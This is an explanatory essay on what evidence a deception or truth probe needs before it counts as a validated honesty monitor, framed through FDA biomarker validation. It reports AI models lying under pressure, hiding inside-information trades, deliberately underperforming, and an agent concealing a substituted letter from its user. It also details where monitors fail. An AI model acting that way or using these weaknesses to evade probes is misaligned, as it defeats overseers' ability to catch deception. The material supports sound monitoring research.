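# What evidence should be required before a representation probe counts as a validated honesty monitor

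## Honesty probes and the vocabulary of biomarker validation

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long vector of numbers for every token, and these vectors are the model's activations. A representation probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a label from activations. A truth probe predicts whether a statement is true or false, and a deception probe predicts whether a response is honest or deceptive. An honesty monitor is a probe made ready for use on one model, with a fixed layer, a rule for combining tokens, a threshold, and a prescribed response when a score crosses it.

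One reason to monitor activations is that a model could write a harmless-looking answer while its internal reasoning served some other end, and a reviewer who saw only the answer would miss it. Probes also need little extra compute, because the model computes its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that led Google to run probes in the public versions of its Gemini models to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks. Dishonesty is harder to detect than these requests, which appear in the prompt, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model takes to be true.

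Doctors face a similar difficulty when they infer a hidden disease from an easily obtained lab measurement. Medicine has a vocabulary for the evidence required to validate such a measurement, and most of it applies to probes.

### How a probe is built

The researcher first collects two kinds of responses, such as honest and deceptive ones, runs each through the model, and saves the activation vector for every token at one layer, often near the middle. In Llama-3.3-70B, the Meta model used in much of this research, each vector holds 8,192 numbers. The researcher then fits a logistic regression, which finds a weight for each number, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum is high on deceptive text and low on honest text. The fitting procedure penalizes the classifier by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, so a confident mistake adds a much larger penalty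 than a hesitant one.

To score a new response, the monitor applies the weights to each token and averages the results. For a response of *n* tokens, the linear probe in Kramár and colleagues has the score

*s* = (1/*n*) × (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ)

where *x*₁ is the activation vector of the first token, *w* is the vector of weights, and *w*·*x*₁ means "multiply the two vectors number by number and add up". A logistic function then squeezes the score and the constant *b* into a value between 0 and 1:

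*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s* + *b*))

The monitor raises an alarm when *p* exceeds a threshold. Suppose a response has three tokens that score 4, −1 and 3. The average is 2, and with *b* at zero the logistic function gives 0.88, which would raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9. Training sets the weights but not the threshold, so someone has to choose the threshold, usually by scoring harmless text and finding the value that only 1% of it exceeds.

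Averaging is also a design choice, and its drawback is that one false clause in a long honest answer barely changes the mean. Kramár and colleagues had the same problem with long prompts and got better results from a probe that uses the highest-scoring token. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving ask the model whether it has just lied and read the activations at its yes-or-no answer. The probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026) use activations from six layers and every token of the last exchange. Although all of these are called "probes", a result for one design is weak evidence about another.

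### The Goldowsky-Dill probe

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (ICML 2025), in which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tried two training sets.

One dataset consists of paired instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which builds on the method, gives the wording. The honest version reads "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other version replaces "honest" with "deceptive". The same factual statement follows each instruction, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. The researchers insert this statement as though the model had written it, which makes the data off-policy. They also discard the last five tokens, so the probe sees "The blue whale is the" but not the word that would make the sentence true or false. Since both copies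 of the response are identical, any difference in activations must come from the instruction. Natarajan and colleagues interpret that difference as the model's intent to deceive.

Later teams describe the recipe in slightly different ways. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) give the key word as "dishonest", while Natarajan's team gives it as "deceptive". Von Klinski's team trains on all the tokens that remain after the cut, whereas Cooney and colleagues use only the last five of these.

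The other training set uses role-play. Each item puts a character in a simple situation with a concrete reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone, and the probe learns to predict which the model did.

Goldowsky-Dill's team then tested whether probes trained on such simple material would work in more realistic settings, where Llama-3.3-70B deceived to achieve a goal. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reuses four of the test sets and describes their contents. GPT-4o sorted the responses into honest, ambiguous and deceptive.

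| Test set | Situation | Honest | Ambiguous | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | A simple scenario with an opportunity to lie | 59 | 140 | 172 |
| Insider trading, report | Acting as a trader, the model decides whether to admit that it used inside information | 194 | 218 | 61 |
| Insider trading, confirm | Having hidden the trade's origin, the model faces a request to confirm that it used no inside information | 38 | 29 | 84 |
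| Sandbagging | Under instruction, the model underperforms on some tasks and behaves normally on others | 375 | 379 | 246 |

Yoo and Skapars dropped the ambiguous responses, 766 of 1,995 (38%), before running their own experiments. A deployed monitor would have to score those as well.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that their probe achieved an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999 across their test sets. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores above a randomly chosen honest one. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. Cooney and colleagues later found an apparent calibration error in the released code. When they corrected it, the detection rate on the role-play set fell from 96% to 73.2%.

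The 1% is the false-alarm rate on chat unrelated to deception. An overseer would care more about the rate on a trader who had the chance to hide a trade but disclosed it, which the 1% does not measure. Natarajan and colleagues note that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses. Goldowsky-Dill's team called probes of this kind promising for future monitoring but judged current performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

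### Reading the accuracy figures

To illustrate these measures, consider a deception probe that scores fifteen responses, five deceptive and ten honest. The deceptive responses score 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60. Nine of the honest responses score below 0.50, and the tenth, a piece of fiction, scores 0.90. Deception probes often misclassify fiction as deceptive.

There are 50 ways to pair a deceptive response with an honest one. The deceptive response has the higher score in 45 of them, so the AUROC is 45/50, or 0.90. In the notation of Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, with *S*⁺ for the score of a random positive example and *S*⁻ for that of a random negative one,

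AUROC = Pr(*S*⁺ > *S*⁻) + ½ Pr(*S*⁺ = *S*⁻)

so a tie counts as half a win. Guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the probe ranks honest responses above deceptive ones more often than not.

The AUROC does not depend on a threshold. At a threshold of 0.55, the monitor flags all five deceptive responses and one honest one. Its true positive rate, the share of deceptive responses it flags, is 100%. Its false positive rate, the share of honest responses it flags, is 10%. Some papers report balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the share of honest responses left unflagged, which here is 95%. If the operator cannot tolerate a false alarm on the one honest response, the threshold has to rise to 0.90, where the monitor flags nothing, even though its AUROC is still 0.90.

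*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI agents under pressure while they carry out errands with software tools, includes a probe for false reports with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 7 of 37 deceptive runs. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. The AUROC alone does not show how much detection varies with the threshold. Gao criticizes the field's habit of quoting AUROC because an operator deploys a scoring rule and a threshold, and must respond to the alarms they produce.

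A false positive rate also needs to specify whether it applies to each turn or to a whole run. In *AgentDecept*, the 1% false positive rate applies to each turn of a conversation, while the catch rate applies to whole runs. Gao calculates that if each of ten independent turns carries a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in the whole task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 40%.

### False statements, lies and deception

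Papers on probes use "false", "lying", "deceptive" and "dishonest" almost interchangeably, and the words pick out different things.

A statement is false if it does not match the facts, whatever the speaker believes. A model that names the wrong capital city out of ignorance has said something false but has not lied. Von Klinski and colleagues follow the philosopher Don Fallis, who holds that a speaker lies by stating something it believes to be false. On that definition, a speaker with mistaken beliefs can lie while saying something true.

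Cooney and colleagues adopt nearly the same definition. They leave out the intention to deceive, which everyday usage normally also requires. They add that the model must know it is lying in the context where it speaks, so holding the contrary belief only in another conversation is not enough. For example, a model trained to claim that the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or it may produce the sentence by reflex, without any belief about it.

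Deception is the attempt to leave someone with a false belief, and it does not require a false statement. In one *AgentDecept* task, an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to send a resignation letter, but the file turned out to be empty. The agent wrote replacement text, attached it, and did not mention the substitution in its report to the user. Even a perfect lie detector could find nothing wrong with the report if it scored each sentence separately. *AgentDecept* classes such cases as concealment, which accounted for 14 of the 58 deceptive Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs that the judges could classify.

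"Dishonesty" is the loosest of these words. It usually covers both lying and deceiving, but in the probe literature it can also mean only "produced under an instruction to be dishonest". In the paired-instruction training set, for example, every item labeled deceptive is a fragment of a factual statement that the model did not choose to write, and none is a lie. The test results suggest that a probe trained on this set may still detect lies, but its training labels are no assurance that it does.

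### What medicine asks of a biomarker

In 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) set out to agree on terms, because loose definitions were making evidence harder to judge. Their working group produced the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary that the agencies have since revised. Five of its terms matter most for probes.

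A biomarker is a defined characteristic measured as an indicator of normal processes, disease processes or responses to treatment. It can be a molecule, an image or a blood pressure reading.

Analytical validation establishes that a test's accuracy, precision and similar measurement properties are acceptable under a specified protocol. The glossary states explicitly that this does not show that the test is useful.

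Clinical validation establishes that a test "acceptably identifies, measures, or predicts the concept of interest". For a diagnostic test, investigators compare its results with a reference diagnosis and compute sensitivity (the true positive rate) and specificity (100% minus the false positive rate).

A biomarker is qualified when a regulator concludes, after a formal process, that drug developers can rely on it for a particular interpretation within one stated context of use.

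Clinical utility is the conclusion that a given use of a test will improve health on balance or provide useful information for diagnosis, treatment or prevention.

Prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein measured in men's blood, shows how a test can pass one stage of validation and do poorly at the next. A competent laboratory can measure PSA concentration accurately and repeatably, which satisfies the analytical stage. But PSA is much less dependable as a sign of cancer in a man with no diagnosis, because benign enlargement and inflammation of the prostate also raise it. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group lists PSA for a different use, monitoring the disease in patients who already have prostate cancer. The laboratory procedure is the same in both uses, but the patients and the question the doctor wants answered are different.

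A biomarker can predict an outcome well and still lack clinical utility. After a heart attack, having more than ten premature ventricular beats an hour strongly predicts sudden death. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trials, doctors gave patients drugs that suppressed these beats very effectively, but the drugs markedly increased mortality.

*Biomarker Validation* (2019) describes validation as a process of gathering evidence that must fit the proposed use. The exploratory studies that first identify a biomarker are typically not enough to validate it. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group expects investigators to plan and collect separate evidence on how the test performs.

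### From biomarker to probe

The glossary describes a test as a system of materials, a measuring procedure, and criteria for interpreting the result. In an honesty monitor, these correspond to saved activations, a probe, and a threshold with its prescribed response. The glossary's other terms also have counterparts.

| Medical term | Counterpart for a probe | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
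| Biomarker | The score of one fixed probe on one named model | The developer leaves the layer or the token rule unspecified |
| Analytical validation | Evidence that another team, running the same probe on the same responses, gets the same scores, and that the threshold yields the stated false positive rate | A correction to the code changes the catch rate by 20 points |
| Clinical validation | Evidence that high scores pick out lies by the monitored model, checked against an independent way of knowing which responses are lies | High scores follow fiction and role-play |
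| Qualification | Acceptance for one stated use by whoever answers for the decision | An operator uses a probe accepted for sorting transcripts to block replies automatically |
| Clinical utility | Evidence that overseers who act on the alarms do better than they would without the probe | Reviewers drown in false alarms, or a monitor that reads the text catches the same cases |

In these terms, the results of Goldowsky-Dill's team are early evidence for clinical validation. The probe's scores tracked the labels in several settings unlike its training data, a stronger result than many discovery studies report. The results do not show that the probe would do as well on another population of lies, and the figures of 95 to 99% in the abstract do not measure utility.

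The mapping from biomarker validation to honesty probes is an analogy, and each requirement should be tested separately against published probes. In the analogy's favour, both fields use an easily obtained number in place of a condition that is difficult or impossible to observe directly, and errors in either direction do harm. The analogy may fail in at least three ways.

The FDA's *About Biomarkers and Qualification* states that the agency qualifies a biomarker, not the method of measuring it. This distinction works for PSA, a molecule that exists whether or not anyone tests for it. It is hard to apply to a probe, because the direction the probe reads in the activations is derived from its training data. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B, varying the paired instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the instructions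 accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the layer for 2.7%. Rewording a prompt may change what the probe measures.

Doctors can also often settle a doubtful case by other means, such as a biopsy. No comparable test exists for what a language model believes, and the substitutes have their own problems.

Finally, human biology changes little from year to year, so validating a PSA assay on one group of men gives some evidence of how it will perform on the next. Developers replace language models within months, however, and a probe's weights have no meaning in a model with different activations. Cooney and colleagues fitted new detectors for every model they studied, including each version they had fine-tuned from the same base. If evidence becomes outdated that quickly, a validation procedure for probes must be practical to repeat for each new model.

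## Context of use: what the probe's score will be used to decide

How much evidence a probe needs depends on what someone will do with its score. An auditor who uses a probe to choose which transcripts to read first can tolerate many errors, because reading an honest transcript wastes only a few minutes. A company that cites the same probe as proof that its new model has no hidden goals can tolerate very few. The FDA asks anyone who wants a biomarker qualified to first state its intended use, and calls this statement the context of use.

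### The FDA's definition

FDA's *Context of Use*, an advice page for applicants, defines the term as a concise description of a biomarker's specified use in drug development. The description gives the biomarker's category in the BEST glossary, such as diagnostic, prognostic or safety, and its intended use, which can include the patients, the stage of disease, the phase of the trial and how the drug works. Each application covers a single context of use.

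One of the FDA's examples of a context of use is a safety biomarker for detecting acute drug-induced damage to the kidney tubules of male rats. This does not cover female rats, slow damage or people. In December 2025, the FDA (2025) qualified the mineral density of the hip bone, measured with an X-ray scan, as a surrogate endpoint in trials of osteoporosis drugs for post-menopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. A surrogate endpoint stands in for the outcome patients care about, in this case broken bones.

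By this standard, "a deception probe for Llama-3.3-70B" is an incomplete context of use because it gives the category and the model but leaves out the decision, who makes it, and the kind of responses the probe will score.

### How the use determines the evidence

FDA's draft guidance *Biomarker Qualification* (2018) describes how to decide what evidence a biomarker needs. The applicant first describes the need by explaining what existing tests cannot do and what the new one would add. The evidence required then depends on the context of use and on the benefits and risks of relying on the biomarker in that context. The FDA can accept more uncertainty if the benefits far outweigh the risks, or if other safeguards would limit the damage from a wrong result. It expects stronger evidence if the benefits only just outweigh the risks.

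The FDA illustrates the risks with a safety biomarker meant to detect a drug's toxicity early. If the test misses the toxicity, trial participants may suffer serious reactions. If it raises a false alarm, the developer may abandon a promising drug. Running the new test alongside existing safety checks reduces both risks. By the same reasoning, a probe that supplements other honesty monitors needs less evidence than one used alone, provided that the others do not miss the same lies.

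The framework does not specify a minimum accuracy. The FDA writes that there are "no set quantitative criteria" for deciding whether a biomarker tracks an outcome closely enough. A calculation shows why a universal minimum would not work. Suppose a monitor scores 20 lies and 1,000 honest responses, and the operator can choose between two thresholds.

| Threshold | Lies caught | Honest responses flagged | Misses | False alarms |
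|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 10% | 1 | 100 |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 8 | 1 |

The low threshold avoids seven misses but adds 99 false alarms. It is the better choice only if a miss does more than 99/7, or about 14, times as much harm as a false alarm. An auditor looking for sabotage would probably accept the extra false alarms, but a company whose software blocks every flagged reply might not.

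Drug companies sometimes complain that the FDA treats similar biomarkers differently. In the *Preliminary Policy Roadmap* (2026) from Duke-Margolis, a health policy institute at Duke University, regulators respond that outcomes may differ because the use, the body of evidence or the risk of the decision differs. People who compare probes should expect similar differences, since even a single probe could reasonably pass for audits and fail for automatic blocking.

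### The framework's status and a proposal for tiers

The evidentiary framework is not binding. In August 2026, nearly eight years after publishing it for comment, the FDA still labeled it a draft and "not for implementation". FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), which lists the documents the agency's drug center planned to publish that year, includes no revision of it. The term "context of use" has a firmer basis because Congress wrote it into law in 2016.

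Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026), a white paper from a US advocacy group, objects that qualification is all-or-nothing. Applicants must assemble a complete package before they receive any formal recognition, although evidence usually accumulates piece by piece. Of the 61 biomarker projects that had entered the program by July 2025, only 8 had achieved qualification. The group proposes four tiers:

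| Tier | Evidence | What it would permit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool validation | The test measures accurately and reproducibly | Collecting data in trials |
| 2. Exploratory recognition | Early clinical evidence makes the biomarker plausible | Exploratory analysis |
| 3. Development qualification | The biomarker is associated with the outcome | Lower-risk uses such as selecting trial participants, and riskier uses within a single drug program |
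| 4. Full qualification | The association is consistent across studies or populations | Riskier uses, such as surrogate endpoints, across many drug programs |

Formal tiers would require Congress to change the law, which treats qualification as a single decision. Ten of the working group's nineteen members work for drug manufacturers, which would benefit from earlier recognition. Still, the FDA's draft already included the central idea that riskier uses need more evidence.

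Tiers would suit probes, since a team could show that a score is reproducible long before anyone knows whether it detects hidden goals. Friends of Cancer Research also argue that a laboratory that adopts a newer test for the same biomarker should have to revalidate the measurement but not the biomarker's link to disease. This exemption transfers badly to probes, because a probe retrained on different instructions may respond to a different property of the model. Its developer would also have to show again that the score detects what it is meant to detect.

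### Four uses for a probe

The table gives four possible contexts of use, written roughly in the FDA's format, for a language model called M.

| Context of use | Who acts on the score | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic score to choose which of M's stored transcripts auditors read first | An auditor, who reads the transcript and looks for other evidence | The lie goes unread unless another method finds it | A few minutes of the auditor's time |
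| Monitoring score to hold M's reports on coding tasks until a person has reviewed them | The reviewer on duty | A user accepts a false report and builds on it | The user waits, and a reviewer who sees too many false alarms may stop reading carefully |
| Diagnostic score to support the claim, in a safety argument for releasing M, that M does not believe it has a hidden goal | The executives or regulators who decide on release | They release a dangerous model, with unwarranted confidence | They delay a safe model and search for a goal that does not exist |
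| Response score to decide which of M's answers to reward or filter out in training | The training software, usually with no person checking each score | Training reinforces a lie | Training discourages an honest answer |

An auditor acts on high scores and can check each one by reading further, but a safety argument relies on low scores, and nobody has a reason to recheck a lie that the probe scores as honest. The true positive rate therefore matters most for the safety argument. It is also harder to estimate than the false positive rate, because researchers have plenty of honest text but no confirmed examples of a highly capable model lying to protect a hidden goal.

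A live alarm scores everything the model writes, so if lies are rare, even a low false positive rate can leave the reviewer with many more false alarms than real ones. The reviewer also has less time than an auditor, because a user is waiting.

### The weak hope and the strong hope

Cooney and colleagues, writing in June 2026, make a similar distinction between two "hopes" for lie detectors.

The weak hope is that a detector will be useful as one auditing tool among many. Moderate accuracy is enough for this, even if the detector responds to something that accompanies lying, such as general misbehavior, rather than to lying itself. One argument for focusing on the weak hope is that overseers ultimately want to prevent harmful behavior, whatever the model believes. A model could also have a harmful goal without being aware of it. It could then deny the goal honestly, and a perfect lie detector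 would not flag the denial.

The strong hope is that a detector will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as the paper's example that, with at least 95% probability, model M does not believe it has goal G. The argument for pursuing this is that the most dangerous models may have to know their own goals to carry out a coherent plan across many conversations without being caught. A single harmful act could be a mistake that will never recur. Evidence that the model also held a harmful goal would be a stronger sign that more harmful acts will follow.

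Researchers can test the weak hope by building a model that pursues a hidden goal and measuring whether the detector helps catch it. To test the strong hope, they must also show that the model believed the opposite of what it said.

Existing detectors are not accurate enough for the strong hope. On the open-weight model GLM 5.1, the best detector that Cooney and colleagues built from a single layer of activations reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on lies the model told under instruction. Suppose a detector is right 91% of the time on both lies and honest answers, and that an evaluator initially thinks it equally likely that a model does or does not know of a hidden goal. The model denies having one, and the detector scores the denial as honest. The probability that the denial is a lie is now

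0.5 × 0.09 / (0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.91) = 9%

The evaluator can be 91% confident, which is short of 95%. Asking again will help little if the detector repeats its mistakes. An evaluator with good independent reasons to trust the model would reach 95%, but much of that confidence would come from those reasons. Cooney's team concludes that the strong hope is well out of reach for current methods and that the weak hope remains plausible.

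Of the four uses in the table, the audit clearly belongs to the weak hope and the safety argument to the strong one. A live alarm is closer to the weak hope if the reviewer can check the response another way. If the reviewer cannot, and defers to the score instead, the alarm needs much stronger evidence.

### Why a good diagnostic marker can be a bad surrogate

Osteoporosis trials traditionally counted fractures, which required very many patients and years of follow-up. Bone density scans were already the gold standard for diagnosing the disease, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA green-lights bone scan measurements in osteoporosis trials*. Yet getting bone density accepted as a surrogate for fractures took 12 years, and IFP's *Proxy Praxis* notes that no other surrogate endpoint has been fully validated under the FDA's program.

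Diagnosis and surrogacy require different evidence. A diagnostic marker only has to differ between people with the disease and people without it. For a surrogate, a treatment's effect on the marker must also predict its effect on the outcome. Fever is a useful sign of infection, but aspirin lowers the fever without killing the bacteria, so researchers who measured only temperature in a trial would wrongly conclude that aspirin cures infections. A treatment can also cause harm that the marker doesn't reflect, as the heart drugs did in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trials.

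Comparing patients at a single point in time cannot rule out either problem. The bone density researchers therefore analyzed 52 randomized trials (University of Sheffield, *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development*). The measure they proposed applies to groups of patients. It is the difference between the treated and placebo groups in the average change in hip density over 24 months. They also tested whether the result held for drugs that work in different ways (Vilaca, Lui and colleagues, 2025, *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*). This matters because a new drug might raise density without strengthening bone.

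Training a model to score low on a deception probe treats a low score as a surrogate for honesty, but the score could fall without the model becoming more honest.

### One probe, or one for each threat?

A context of use should also specify the kind of lie, if different lies need different probes. In a paper first titled *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan and colleagues argue that they do, and advise developers to train a probe for the kind of deception that worries them most.

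Their argument starts from the finding that the instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance among their Gemma probes. The choice of factual statements accounted for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. When they repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair's share was 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and on Gemma they tried only three layers. The result shows that wording matters a great deal, but not that each kind of lie needs its own wording.

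To test that, the team took sixteen kinds of deception from a 1991 book, including white lies, bluffing, concealment and forgery. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a pair of instructions for each, one honest and one dishonest. For concealment, the honest instruction is "Be transparent about the basis for your claims" and the dishonest one is "Conceal how you know things or omit relevant context". The researchers trained a probe on each pair and ran every probe on ten test sets of responses that Gemma had written.

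They compared three ways of choosing a probe. The default pair from Goldowsky-Dill's team gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best all-round probe, which they selected on 150 responses kept out of the final test, gave 0.721, a gain of 0.032. Choosing the best of the sixteen specialized probes separately for each test set gave 0.797, a gain of 0.108. The gains varied widely:

| Test set | Default pair | Best specialized probe |
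|---|---|---|
| The model tries to convince a user of a claim | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| The model writes disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| The model deliberately underperforms | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| The model is under pressure to lie about facts it knows | 0.374 | 0.697 |

In the last row, the default probe scored the honest response as more deceptive than the lie in more than half of comparisons. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson, and a customer asked whether the company had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, and the default probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on instructions to tell outright lies scored it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may react to a model that tells the truth when its role calls for a lie. The improvement to 0.697 is large, but a probe with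 that AUROC still misranks about three in ten pairs of honest and deceptive responses.

The researchers chose the best of sixteen probes for each test set after seeing the results, and the highest of sixteen scores will usually look good even if the probes are equally accurate. If each measured AUROC had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of sixteen equally accurate probes would appear about 0.05 better than it really was, which is nearly half the reported average gain. The real errors are probably correlated, because all the probes score the same responses, and that would make the inflation smaller. The FDA warns of the same problem when investigators test many candidate biomarkers, and recommends an analysis plan that corrects for it.

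Natarajan's team acknowledges the problem, calling the 0.797 a "post-hoc oracle" result, and offers two further tests. In one, they randomly split each test set in half ten times, each time choosing the best probe on one half and ranking all sixteen on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, against 6.25% by chance. This is good evidence that the differences between probes are not just noise. But the method needs labeled examples of the lies in question to choose a probe, so it does not help an operator who has none.

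The other test avoids that difficulty. For each kind of deception, the researchers generated new responses, using prompts worded differently from the training instructions, and tested the probe designed for that kind. That probe had a real but uneven advantage: it beat the default in 12 of 16 cases and ranked among the top three in 8, compared with 3 expected by chance. The right probe was also easy to choose because the prompt told the model which kind of deception to practice, whereas an operator monitoring a model in real use would have to guess the kind.

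Of the sixteen probes, those for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave highly correlated scores, and the team concludes that the sixteen pairs probably capture fewer than sixteen underlying directions. When Cooney and colleagues used the more varied training sets from this work in their own version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. They were testing a general detector on a mixture of lies, so the result is evidence against using varied training data to improve a general probe. It does not show whether a specialized probe works better on its own kind of lie.

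Running many specialized probes at once produces more false alarms. If sixteen independent probes each flag 1% of honest responses, about 15% of honest responses (1 − 0.99¹⁶) will be flagged by at least one probe. Overlap between the probes would lower that figure, but it would also reduce the benefit of having sixteen. An auditor with a specific suspicion can avoid the problem by running only the relevant probe. A safety argument also has to cover lies that nobody anticipated, so it requires either a reason to believe the specialized probes cover every relevant kind of lie or a general probe. A general probe would be more plausible if models represent truth in the same way across many subjects and situations.

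## Analytical validity: whether the score and its threshold are reproducible

Any probe, general or specialized, must produce a dependable score before anyone can judge what the score means. IMDRF (2017), a forum of medical device regulators, asks whether medical software correctly processes its input to generate "accurate, reliable, and precise output data". For a probe, the equivalent questions are whether a response gets the same score on another day or on another team's computers, and whether a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest responses actually flags 1%.

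### What a laboratory checks

*Verification of quantitative analytical methods in medical laboratories* (Abdel Ghafar and El-Masry, 2021) describes the checks a laboratory makes before it adopts a new test.

Accuracy is how close a result comes to the accepted true value. A laboratory can check it by measuring a reference material of known value three times a day for five days and comparing the average with that value. A probe has no such reference material, because its score is whatever its weights produce. A team can still check that the code computes the score the developer described, and that the threshold has the false positive rate the developer claimed.

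Precision is how closely repeated measurements agree. It has three levels: repeatability (the same operator, instrument and reagents over a short period), intermediate precision (one laboratory over a longer period, with new operators or calibrations) and reproducibility (different laboratories and instruments). For a probe, repeatability means running the same weights twice on the same machine. Intermediate precision could include a new random seed, batch size or number format, and reproducibility means using another team's implementation.

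To find detection limits, a laboratory first measures blanks, samples that contain none of the substance. *Development and preliminary evaluation toward a new tuberculosis treatment monitoring tool* quotes a laboratory guideline that defines the limit of blank as the highest reading expected from such a sample. A common formula is the mean of the blanks plus 1.645 standard deviations, which about 5% of blanks exceed if their values follow a bell curve. A probe's threshold is a limit of blank with honest responses as the blanks, usually set so that 1% of them exceed it.

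The limit of detection is the lowest concentration that the test consistently detects. For a probe, this might be the smallest proportion of false text in an answer that it reliably flags. A developer could find it by inserting one false sentence into honest answers of increasing length.

Interference is a change in the result caused by something other than the substance being measured. Burst red cells, bilirubin and fat commonly interfere with blood tests. A laboratory tests for interference by adding the interfering substance at its maximum concentration, then lowering the amount until the result is valid again. For a probe, the equivalents are typing errors, rewording and chat formatting.

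### A threshold set on tokens instead of responses

When Cooney and colleagues re-implemented the Goldowsky-Dill probe, they could match its reported performance only by following the released code where it appeared to differ from the published method. The method averages the token scores in each response, so only 1% of these averages should exceed the threshold on harmless text. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the calibration responses. When Cooney's team set it using one score per response, the true positive rate on the role-play set fell from 96% to 73.2%.

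The probe caught fewer lies after the correction, so the correct threshold must have been higher. This is surprising. Averaging smooths out extreme values, so one would expect the averages to have a lower 99th percentile than the tokens, and the correction to lower the threshold.

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how this can happen. Suppose the calibration set has 100 honest replies. Ninety-five have 200 tokens each, with token scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The other five have 10 tokens each, and every token scores 0.6.

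| | Replies | Share of replies | Tokens | Share of tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 95 | 95% | 19,000 | 99.7% | 0.05 |
| Short | 5 | 5% | 50 | 0.3% | 0.6 |

The short replies contain so few tokens that the 99th percentile of the pooled token scores falls among the long replies' scores, at about 0.1. But the monitor scores whole replies, and each of the five short ones averages 0.6, so it flags 5% of honest replies instead of 1%. To flag no more than 1%, the threshold would have to be at least 0.6. The monitor would then miss a lie that averages 0.4, which it catches at the faulty threshold.

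Something other than reply length may have lowered the threshold in the real case. Either way, the error would not show up in the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. Cooney's team found the error because the original researchers had released their code. Goldowsky-Dill's team had also warned that the threshold was unstable, and that a small change, such as using a different layer, could greatly alter the share of lies caught.

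### Number formats, seeds, layers and token rules

A model's activations can vary slightly between runs because computers round the results of arithmetic, and a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order when it handles more prompts at once. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tests whether this variation affects probes. The researchers trained 768 probes on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, each with one number format and a batch size of four, and tested them with other formats and batch sizes. Across 5,568 measurements, the format used in training changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. Repeating the procedure on the same stored activations reproduced every accuracy figure exactly.

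Compressing a model can have larger effects. Operators often quantize models, storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) examines models that had picked up a preference from seemingly unrelated training data. Reducing the weights from 16 bits to 8 changed nothing. At 4 bits the models remained fluent but the preference shifted, and at 3 bits even the original model's answers deteriorated. The experiment measured behavior, not probe scores, but it suggests that validating a probe on a 16-bit model is weak evidence about how the probe will perform on a 4-bit copy.

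The random seed matters mainly through which examples end up in the training set. It should matter little to the fitting itself, because a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports results over three seeds for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. The standard deviation of the AUROC was below 0.02 for 10 of 11 models. But when the researchers moved probes between datasets, the standard deviation rose to about 0.20 for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. With that much variation, a run that gives 0.80 could easily have given 0.60 with another seed.

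Different layers and token rules can also seem to work about equally well until the test data changes. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B with paired instructions. In cross-validation on the training data, the AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, so this data gave almost no guidance on which layer to use. The token rule also made little difference on familiar data. A logistic regression probe scored 1.000 when it averaged over tokens and 0.996 when it used only the last one. On two unfamiliar test sets combined, it scored 0.722 with averaging and 0.571 with only the last token.

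*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found the same pattern in probes that estimate a model's uncertainty. Averaging over the response worked best on unfamiliar data, and using the last token worked no better than using a token chosen at random.

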